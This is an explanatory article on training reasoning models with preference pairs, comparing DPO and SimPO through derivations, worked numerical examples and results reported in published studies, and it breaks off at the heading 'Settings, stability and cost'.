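# DPO or SimPO for training reasoning models: how the methods differ and how much the choice matters

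## What are preference pairs, and where do they enter the training of a reasoning model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) train a language model on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Both methods raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO, introduced in 2023, measures this change against a frozen copy of the model, while SimPO, introduced in 2024, doesn't use a copy. Their inventors tested both mainly on chat and similar writing tasks, where "better" roughly means that a reader would prefer the answer. Developers have since applied such methods to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before stating an answer that is usually either right or wrong. For these models, it is much less clear which method is better, or whether the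 choice of method matters as much as the choice of training data.

### The log-probability of an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step probabilities. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, accordingly treat the model as a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions: the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The product quickly becomes tiny, so programs work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

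log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of n tokens, and π is the policy.

Each token's log-probability is at most 0, so adding a token either lowers an answer's total log-probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A 100-token answer then has a log-probability of about −10.5 and a 1,000-token answer about −105, even though the model is equally sure of every token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, call this a length bias. Dividing by the number of tokens removes it in this example, since both answers average −0.105 per token. The bias matters more for reasoning than for chat because two attempts at the same mathematics problem can differ by thousands of tokens.

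### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of supplied answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write its objective as the sum above, totaled over every example in the dataset, in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation so that only the answer's tokens change the model.

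SFT trains a model to imitate supplied answers, so its value depends on the answers available. For example, in *Olmo 3*, which describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that a model already fine-tuned on a large set of worked solutions got worse after further fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model. SFT also treats every token of a supplied answer as correct and gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

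A preference pair supplies that contrast. It consists of a prompt, a *chosen* answer and a *rejected* answer. The labels are relative. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and that a model can still learn from the pair if the labelling is good. Developers make these pairs in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

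The original way to collect preference pairs is to ask people which of two answers is better. The main advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Human labelling is still expensive, and Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Lambert also warns that labellers' habits, such as favouring long answers or certain formatting, pass into the model.

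A cheaper method uses a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single score. For one group of experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt, scored them with a small public model called PairRM, and kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. A general-purpose language model can also rate the answers. For *Tülu 3*, an earlier open recipe from the same institute as Olmo 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) collected answers from several models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that those ratings cost around $10,000.

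Preference pairs can be chosen more objectively in mathematics, because a program can compare each attempt's final answer with the known solution. A correct attempt becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect attempt becomes the rejected one. The check takes little compute and is unaffected by writing style, but it covers only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through a faulty step can still count as chosen. It also produces no pairs for problems where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

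The last method involves no judging. Geng and colleagues took the chosen answer from one model and the rejected answer from a smaller model of the same family, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better. Sometimes it is not, so the labels are noisy. They claim that a model can learn from the *quality delta*, the difference in quality between the two answers, even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes. Ettinger and colleagues built their reasoning pairs the same way, taking chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from a version with about a fiftieth of the parameters.

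So a "preference" may record a person's opinion, a judge model's rating, a verified fact about the final answer, or just the size of the model that wrote the response. The training loss is computed the same way in each case, but the source of the preference may well affect the trained model's ability at mathematics.

### From comparisons to scores

To train on pairs, one needs a formula that connects "A beat B" to numbers. Nearly all the methods here use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

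P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b)

where a and b are the scores and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.1 and B scores 0, then exp(1.1) is about 3, exp(0) is 1, and the model predicts that A wins three times out of four. Scores of 6.1 and 5 give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature. It has stayed in use mostly because it worked in early experiments.

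The corresponding loss for one pair is −log σ(chosen score − rejected score). In the example, it is about 0.29 if A is the chosen answer and about 1.39 if B is. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs in which the rejected answer currently has the higher score.

The older way to use this loss has three stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing their alternative. First comes SFT. In the second stage, developers sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, have people label them, and train a reward model on the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model is typically the fine-tuned language model itself with one extra layer that outputs a number. In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its own answers earn high scores, while a penalty holds it near its starting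 point:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

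The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can drift toward text that the reward model scores unreliably, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured the effect of drift from the starting model on four public datasets of summaries and conversations. Answer quality first rose and then fell as the drift increased.

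This route is laborious because it needs several models in memory and the policy must keep generating new answers throughout the third stage. DPO merges the second and third stages into a single loss on the pairs, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 6* of the same course. It keeps the reference model.

### Reasoning models and the order of training

A reasoning model writes a *reasoning trace*, a series of intermediate steps that can be very long, before its final answer. Ettinger and colleagues allow one such model, Olmo 3 Think, up to 32,768 tokens per answer in their tests. Its developers also trained a related model that answers directly, for users who care more about speed.

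Training usually starts from a base model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then apply SFT on reasoning traces, which generally come from an existing reasoning model. Some add preference training after that. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced by Lambert and colleagues. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and the model receives a fixed reward only if the attempt passes. This works well for mathematics and for programming tasks with tests. For these tasks, RLVR needs neither preference pairs nor a learned reward model.

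SFT comes before RLVR because a model earns no reward from a problem it never solves, and RLVR works better once the model can produce some correct solutions. According to Zhao and colleagues, training on outside answers can show a model behaviour that it would not reliably produce alone, whereas training on its own attempts improves what it already does.

The middle stage, preference training, is optional. Ettinger and colleagues included it, but they note that most recent efforts to build reasoning models did not. They attribute this to a habit of seeing preference training as a way to match human taste rather than to add ability. Only developers who include this stage, or who stop before reinforcement learning because of its cost, have to choose between DPO and SimPO.

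### Where the answers come from

Training is *offline* if it uses a dataset fixed in advance and *online* if it gathers new answers as it proceeds. Writers often confuse this distinction with whether the data are *on-policy*, meaning the model being trained wrote the answers, or *off-policy*, meaning they came from elsewhere. RLVR is normally online and on-policy, while DPO on a public dataset of other models' answers is offline and off-policy.

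Offline training can use data that are close to on-policy. Meng and colleagues, for example, sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, but only once, before training began. The data were not strictly on-policy, because the answers stayed fixed while the model changed with each update. Lambert reports that in work on preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the answers come from the current family of models.

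Tang and colleagues tested whether the source of the answers matters by keeping the loss the same and drawing answers either from a fixed dataset (offline) or from the policy as it trained (online). On all four datasets, online training gave better results for the same amount of drift and reached a higher peak. Offline training improved when the fixed answers resembled those of the starting model.

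Later work found exceptions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, trained three models with DPO on the same prompts, using either the model's own answers or answers from other models, with PairRM as the labeller in both cases. They measured the change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test described below, after one round:

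| Model | Own answers | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +9.5 points | +3.1 points |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT version) | +5.6 points | +12.7 points |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | −1.6 points | +0.2 points |

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model gains most from varied outside answers early in its preference training and from its own answers later. They tested this on five models, the three above and versions of Qwen 2.5 and Pythia. Whether or not the theory of stages holds more widely, the reversal between Llama and Zephyr is large enough that a comparison of two algorithms can mislead if only one of them used the model's own answers. Both studies concern chat and summaries, and neither shows that the pattern holds for mathematics.

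### The tests

Five tests recur in the comparisons of DPO and SimPO.

| Test | Content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic | Share of correct final answers |
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | Share of correct final answers |
| AIME | A yearly American contest on the way to the olympiad, 30 problems a year | Share of correct final answers |
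| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 general requests | GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, compares each answer with one of its own |
| Arena-Hard | 500 mostly technical requests | GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 |

The chat tests report a win rate, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. A high win rate is evidence that an AI judge prefers the model's answers, but only weak evidence that the model is good at mathematics.

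GSM8K is now easy for leading models. The largest version of Tülu 3 scored 95.5%, and Ettinger and colleagues leave the test out of the suite on which they compare Olmo 3 models after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Here it is useful only for comparing training methods on small models, which still have room to improve. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, for example, scored 76.2% after SFT. MATH is becoming easy too, with Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scoring 96.2%. That model has more room to improve on AIME, where it scored 78.1% on the 2025 problems, but the test is very short. Each problem is worth more than three percentage points, so a gap between two methods in a single run can be due to luck alone. Ettinger and colleagues average over 32 attempts at each AIME problem, but not every comparison of preference methods does this.

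## How does DPO work, and why did it become the usual choice?

DPO has the same goal as the older three-stage method: a high average reward, with a penalty for drift from the reference model. This goal has an exact mathematical solution, which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged into a loss that can be computed directly from preference pairs.

### From the objective to the loss

For a single prompt x, the task is to find the policy π that maximises the average of

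r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over answers y sampled from π itself. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

minimise: average of log[ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is the reference model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Over all possible answers these products do not generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each one by their total, Z(x), fixes that. This total, known as the partition function, depends on the prompt but not on π, so the division changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the normalised products, which is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore

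π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and the reference model gives the right one a probability of 0.2. With β = 0.5, the products are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so Z is about 2.28 and the best policy gives the right answer a probability of about 0.65. With β = 5 that probability is only 0.23, and with β = 0.1 it is above 0.999. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model.

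With two answers, Z is easy to compute. A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can add them all up. The formula for the best policy was already known before DPO, but Z made it hard to use. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

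The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r:

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β · log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is DPO's *implicit reward*. DPO fits it to the preference labels just as one would fit a reward model, except that it trains the policy itself. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so restricting rewards to this form loses nothing that matters.

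### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which the parameters would have to change to increase it fastest, is

−β · w · [ ∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x) ]

where w = σ(implicit reward of y_r − implicit reward of y_c). Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight w sets how hard a pair pushes. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical. It rises towards 1 if the policy has shifted in favour of the rejected answer, and it falls towards 0 as the chosen answer pulls ahead, so pairs that the model has already learned lose their influence.

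This weight seems to be important. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers the probability of rejected ones without DPO's weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

As an example, take a pair partway through training:

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Change |
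|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 100 | −60 | −62 | +2 |
| Rejected | 200 | −110 | −106 | −4 |

The policy now makes the chosen answer about 7 times as likely as the reference model does (e² ≈ 7.4), and the rejected answer about 1/55 as likely (e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018). The margin is 2 − (−4) = 6. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.6, so the loss is −log σ(0.6) ≈ 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start of training, and the weight is σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.35, down from 0.5.

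The loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen to −64 and the rejected one's to −114, the margin would still be 6 and the loss still 0.44, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. This drop in the chosen answer's likelihood is called likelihood displacement, and it can be particularly harmful in mathematics.

### What the derivation assumes

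The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a single score per answer explains every comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two ways in which human preferences break this assumption. People can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Different labellers can also want different things, and it is impossible to tell from pairwise labels alone which kinds of labeller produced them.

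Neither problem arises when a program labels mathematics solutions by their final answers, but these labels create another. A correct solution always beats an incorrect one, so the preference probability is 1, which σ reaches only when the difference between the scores is infinite. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, and in principle training could widen the margin indefinitely. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses this by replacing the logistic loss with a squared one that pulls each pair's unscaled margin towards a fixed target, 1/(2β). Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs, which suits data where each attempt has only a pass or fail.

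DPO's other main assumption is that the dataset covers the possible answers. The formula for the best policy includes all of them, but the loss includes only those in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the answers that any policy might write. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the answers that the best policy would write. No dataset of long mathematics solutions comes close to meeting the condition for offline methods.

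For the same reason, DPO restrains the policy less than the explicit penalty in reinforcement learning does. Its loss has no separate penalty term, and Raheja and Pochhi note that the KL constraint holds only at the exact optimum, not before training reaches it. The policy can therefore drift on answers outside the dataset without changing the loss. The derivation shows that DPO and reinforcement learning share a solution under ideal conditions, but experiments are needed to show how closely a real DPO run approaches it.

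### The reference model and its cost

The reference model is usually the SFT model. When the answers in a dataset came from a model that is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference, so that it more closely resembles the model that produced the data.

The reference model serves as a baseline in the loss. In the worked pair, it already favors the chosen answer by 44 (−62 against −106), and the policy favors it by 50. Most of that lead is length bias, since the rejected answer has twice as many tokens. DPO subtracts the 44 and counts only the 6 that training has added. Without the reference model, the pair would score 50 and get almost no weight, mostly because of the difference in length. A method that drops the reference model therefore needs another way to correct for length.

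The baseline depends on the quality of the reference model's probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers to which the reference model assigns very low probability. Solutions copied from a much stronger model could well be among them.

DPO's reference model takes up memory and adds a computation for each answer. It only scores the two answers in each pair and is never updated, so it needs fewer resources than training a second model would. Because its parameters are frozen, its log-probabilities for a fixed dataset don't change. A developer can compute them once before training, store two numbers per pair, and then remove the reference model from memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about 50%, although the reduction depends on how much memory the optimiser takes up. Memory is therefore a weak argument for a reference-free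 method when the dataset is fixed. Precomputing is harder in online training, where each new answer needs a new score.

### How DPO spread

When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce the three-stage method, and by Lambert's account most openly available "aligned" models had gone through only SFT. DPO removed the parts that gave the most trouble, the separate reward model and text generation during training, and the core of its loss takes four lines of code. But Lambert recalls that people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked.

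The best-known early success was Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters from a team at Hugging Face. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned the open base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 generated conversations. For the preference pairs they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models, rated by GPT-4. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. The recipe required no human labelling, and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors.

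A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied DPO to Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. Their 70-billion-parameter version was the largest DPO-trained model at the time and showed that DPO could train models much larger than the 6-billion-parameter ones in the original experiments.

Software then made DPO easy to repeat. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with TRL, an open-source library, and published their full settings as a "handbook" that others could run. Three years later, *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) built on both to test a variant of DPO that adjusts β during training. Each run on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model took less than two hours on four H200 processors. A new method therefore has to compete with one that a small team can run in an afternoon using public data and tested code.

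### How strong was the evidence of quality?

These conveniences would have mattered little if DPO had produced poor models. The early evidence that it produced good ones was encouraging but narrow.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in the three-stage method. In one test, a small model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the true reward. At every level of drift from the reference model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In a second test, on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Human readers chose DPO's summary over PPO's in 58% of cases. For a third test, on dialogue, the team tried a public PPO model but could not get it to do better than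 a 2.8-billion-parameter base model without any preference training, so the test had no useful PPO result.

DPO's inventors obtained those results on short texts, and none of the tasks was mathematical. Raheja and Pochhi cite later studies in which PPO did better than DPO when the preference data lacked diversity.

Zephyr's results are harder to interpret. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 6.86. But the two models also had different base models and different data, so the gap is weak evidence about the algorithms. GPT-4 had also rated the answers that Zephyr learned from, as well as judging the test. Tunstall and colleagues noted that Zephyr was much worse than proprietary models at mathematics and coding. They also found that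 DPO failed badly when applied to the base model without SFT first.

DPO became the usual choice because it was simple, took little compute and gave good enough results, not because anyone had shown it to be the best method for reasoning. Lambert says DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one.

### How much depends on β

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a method that needs little tuning, but later experiments suggest that it needs more than they claimed. They used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and did not search seriously for better values.

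Qu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback with five values of β and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 6.8% before DPO.

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate after DPO | 19.2% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |

Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1, the original default, removed most of the gain, and at 0.8 no gain was left. These scores typically have a standard error of about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop. In the same study, SimPO scored 19.7%, half a point above DPO at its best β. Comparing SimPO only with DPO at β = 0.1 would have shown a lead of 11 points.

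A β of 0.1 may still work well in other setups, because a larger β may need more updates or larger ones. Qu and colleagues kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and trained for one pass through the data. Zephyr used β = 0.1 with the same learning rate, but its three passes and smaller batches gave it many more updates.

The interaction arises because β appears in the gradient twice, once as a multiplier in front and once inside the weight w. For the worked pair, with its margin of 6, the two effects work against each other:

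| β | Scaled margin | Weight w | β × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.485 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.354 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

At β = 0.8, the pair almost stops contributing after a modest change in the policy. At β = 0.01, it keeps nearly its full weight, but the multiplier makes each update small. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives from this that at a fixed learning rate, the policy's drift should first rise and then fall as β grows. Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed this pattern. The model hardly moved at the smallest values of β, while the drift reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent, which makes the effect easy to see. The more common adaptive optimisers rescale the updates and partly hide it, so the peak in an ordinary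 run may be at a different β.

This double role may also explain why writers describe β in opposite ways. Lambert gives the usual description, that a large β keeps the policy near the reference model. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) instead treats a large β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences. The second description can fit better over a short run with small steps.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied β and the learning rate together on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of chat comparisons, but would beat the SFT model in only 73.3%. The worst combinations left the model weaker than before DPO. Good settings for one dataset were also not reliably good for another. For the two largest models, the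 combination that did best with preference data from the Olmo 3 project did worst with UltraFeedback, among the nine combinations tested on both datasets. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the rankings may be due to chance, but chance seems less likely to explain a reversal from best to worst at two model sizes.

Some tasks are less sensitive to β. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports only modest differences between values of β on paraphrase detection, where the chosen and rejected answers are the correct and incorrect labels. A model has many more ways to drift from its reference when it writes long free-form answers, which may be why β matters more there.

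Tuning need not take a great deal of compute. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of a run predicted the final ranking fairly well, whereas the DPO loss on held-out pairs predicted it poorly. The best settings also depend on the test. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat was 4 × 10⁻⁷, but the best for a group of seven tests with fixed scoring, including GSM8K, was five times higher. Results from DPO tuned to win chat comparisons may therefore understate how well DPO can work for reasoning.

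## What does SimPO change, and does its lead over DPO on chat tests hold up?

SimPO and DPO both use a logistic penalty on the difference between two scores, but SimPO calculates the scores without a reference model. Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO on two chat tests with every starting model they tried. Later studies found a similar lead in some settings and almost none in others.

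### The loss and its three changes

For a chosen answer y_c of |y_c| tokens and a rejected answer y_r of |y_r| tokens, SimPO's loss is

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_c|) · log π(y_c | x) − (β / |y_r|) · log π(y_r | x) − γ )

SimPO's loss differs from DPO's in three ways. The score of an answer is β times its average log-probability per token. The loss uses no reference model. It subtracts a constant γ, the target margin, from the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

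The first two changes depend on each other, because averaging replaces the length correction that DPO gets from its reference model. The margin is a separate idea that Meng and colleagues took from work on classifiers, where the size of the gap between two classes affects how well a classifier handles new examples.

Training continues to widen the chosen answer's lead in score after it reaches the target margin γ, but the pair's weight shrinks as the lead grows. When the lead is exactly γ, the argument of σ is 0, the loss is 0.69, and the pair still has half of the maximum weight.

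SimPO's β can't be compared directly with DPO's, because it multiplies a per-token average rather than a total. The recommended values for SimPO are 2 to 2.5, while 0.01 to 0.1 is common for DPO. For a 200-token answer, multiplying the average by 2 is the same as multiplying the total by 0.01.

The pair worked through earlier for DPO gives quite a different result here:

| Measure | Chosen (100 tokens) | Rejected (200 tokens) | Difference |
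|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability, policy | −60 | −110 | +50 |
| Change from the reference model (used by DPO) | +2 | −4 | +6 |
| Average per token, policy (used by SimPO) | −0.60 | −0.55 | −0.05 |

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the argument of σ is 2 × (−0.05) − 1 = −1.1. SimPO's loss is about 1.39 and its weight 0.75, compared with 0.44 and 0.35 for DPO at β = 0.1. The policy ranks the pair correctly by DPO's measure, because training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, but incorrectly by SimPO's, because its average log-probability per token is still slightly lower for the chosen answer. The reference model's averages were further apart, at −0.62 for the chosen answer and −0.53 for the rejected one, so the policy has improved by both measures.

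To reach the target margin, the chosen answer's average log-probability has to exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β = 0.5. If the rejected answer stayed at −0.55, the chosen one would have to rise to −0.05, raising its typical token probability from 55% to 95%. If the chosen answer stayed at −0.60, the rejected one would have to fall to −1.10, lowering its typical token probability from 58% to 33%. A log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit, so there is much more room to lower the rejected answer's average than to raise the chosen one's.

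### How the gradient differs

The gradient of SimPO's loss is

−β · s · [ (1/|y_c|) · ∇ log π(y_c | x) − (1/|y_r|) · ∇ log π(y_r | x) ]

where s = σ(score of y_r − score of y_c + γ).

SimPO's weight s depends on how the policy currently ranks the two answers, whereas DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Every pair therefore starts DPO training with a weight of 0.5. Under SimPO, the worked pair starts at about 0.76, and a pair whose preferred answer already has the target lead starts at 0.5. Early in training, SimPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that the starting model ranks worst.

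The other difference is that SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length. For the worked pair, DPO multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by β × w ≈ 0.035. The rejected answer has twice as many tokens, so it contributes twice as many terms. Meng and colleagues argue that long answers can dominate DPO training for this reason. SimPO instead splits a total of β × s = 1.5 evenly among each answer's tokens, so the multiplier is 0.015 for each chosen token and 0.0075 for each rejected one. The drawback is that each token counts for less in a longer answer.

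In another respect the two losses are closer than they look. DPO's loss also has the form −log σ(scaled difference − margin), if one treats the reference model's part as the margin:

margin = β · (log π_ref(y_c | x) − log π_ref(y_r | x))

For the worked pair, this is 0.1 × 44 = 4.4. In DPO, the reference model thus sets a separate margin for each pair, while SimPO uses one margin for the whole dataset.

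### Is the mismatch in DPO a defect?

The main argument for SimPO's reward, from Meng and colleagues, is that training should reward what guides generation. The finished model writes answers without the reference model, and they take its guide to be roughly the average log-probability. DPO's reward can rank a pair correctly while the average log-probabilities rank it the other way, as in the worked example. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model's reward ranked correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. This mismatch can't occur with SimPO's reward, which is the average log-probability itself.

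The figure is surprising, but it does not show that models trained with DPO write worse answers. One reason is that a language model normally writes one token at a time, either sampling at random according to the probabilities or always taking the likeliest token. Ranking whole answers by their average log-probability is common in beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, and in multiple-choice tests. For their chat tests, Meng and colleagues instead sampled at random on AlpacaEval 2 and took the likeliest token on Arena-Hard.

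A reversed pair can also be optimal under DPO's objective, which deliberately penalizes drift from the reference model. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the best policy at β = 5 raised the right answer's probability only from 0.2 to 0.23, so the wrong answer stayed much more likely even though the reward ranked the two correctly. Such a reversal may still mean that β is too large for the purpose.

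There is also a positive case for keeping a reference model. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, split an answer's log-probability with Bayes' rule:

log π(y | x) = log π(x | y) + log π(y) − log π(x)

The first term measures how closely the answer fits the prompt, the second measures how common the answer is regardless of the prompt, and the last is the same for both answers to a prompt. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" gets a high score from the second term alone. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of that effect, as long as the second term is still similar in the two models, but dividing by length does not remove it.

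Meng and colleagues also found that SimPO's reward agreed with the preference labels on held-out pairs more often than DPO's did. But in their experiments, this agreement was a poor guide to answer quality. As they raised γ, agreement kept improving, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The mismatch between DPO's reward and the likelihood that guides generation was a good reason to try a different reward, but showing that SimPO's is better requires evidence of better answers.

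### Which of the changes matter?

To see what each change contributes, Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation and the margin one at a time. They also added each of them to DPO. They did this with Mistral 7B in two settings. In the Base setting, they repeated Zephyr's recipe. In the Instruct setting, they started from the developer's own instruction-tuned version and used pairs of its own answers. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

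| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO scores well below DPO in both the Base and Instruct settings, and the model produces long, repetitive text. The margin adds 4.7 points in the Base setting but only 1.2 in the Instruct setting, which is about the standard error of one score. SimPO still scores higher than DPO without the margin (γ = 0).

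The results for the two mixed forms are harder to interpret. In the Base setting, DPO with length normalisation came within half a point of SimPO while keeping its reference model, which suggests that most of SimPO's lead there came from length normalisation and little from dropping the reference model. In the Instruct setting, the same change made DPO five points worse. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, since chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones in the Base dataset and about equally long in the Instruct dataset. If they are right, the value of length normalisation depends on how strongly length correlates with preference in the training pairs. Adding a fixed margin to DPO had no effect in one setting and made results somewhat worse in the other, perhaps because the reference model already provides a margin suited to each pair.

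Averaging log-probability over an answer's length does not guarantee short answers, though it does weaken the link between the two measures. On held-out data, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation. But on AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO model in the Base setting wrote answers 26% longer than the DPO model's. When both methods started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's.

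### Settings, stability and cost

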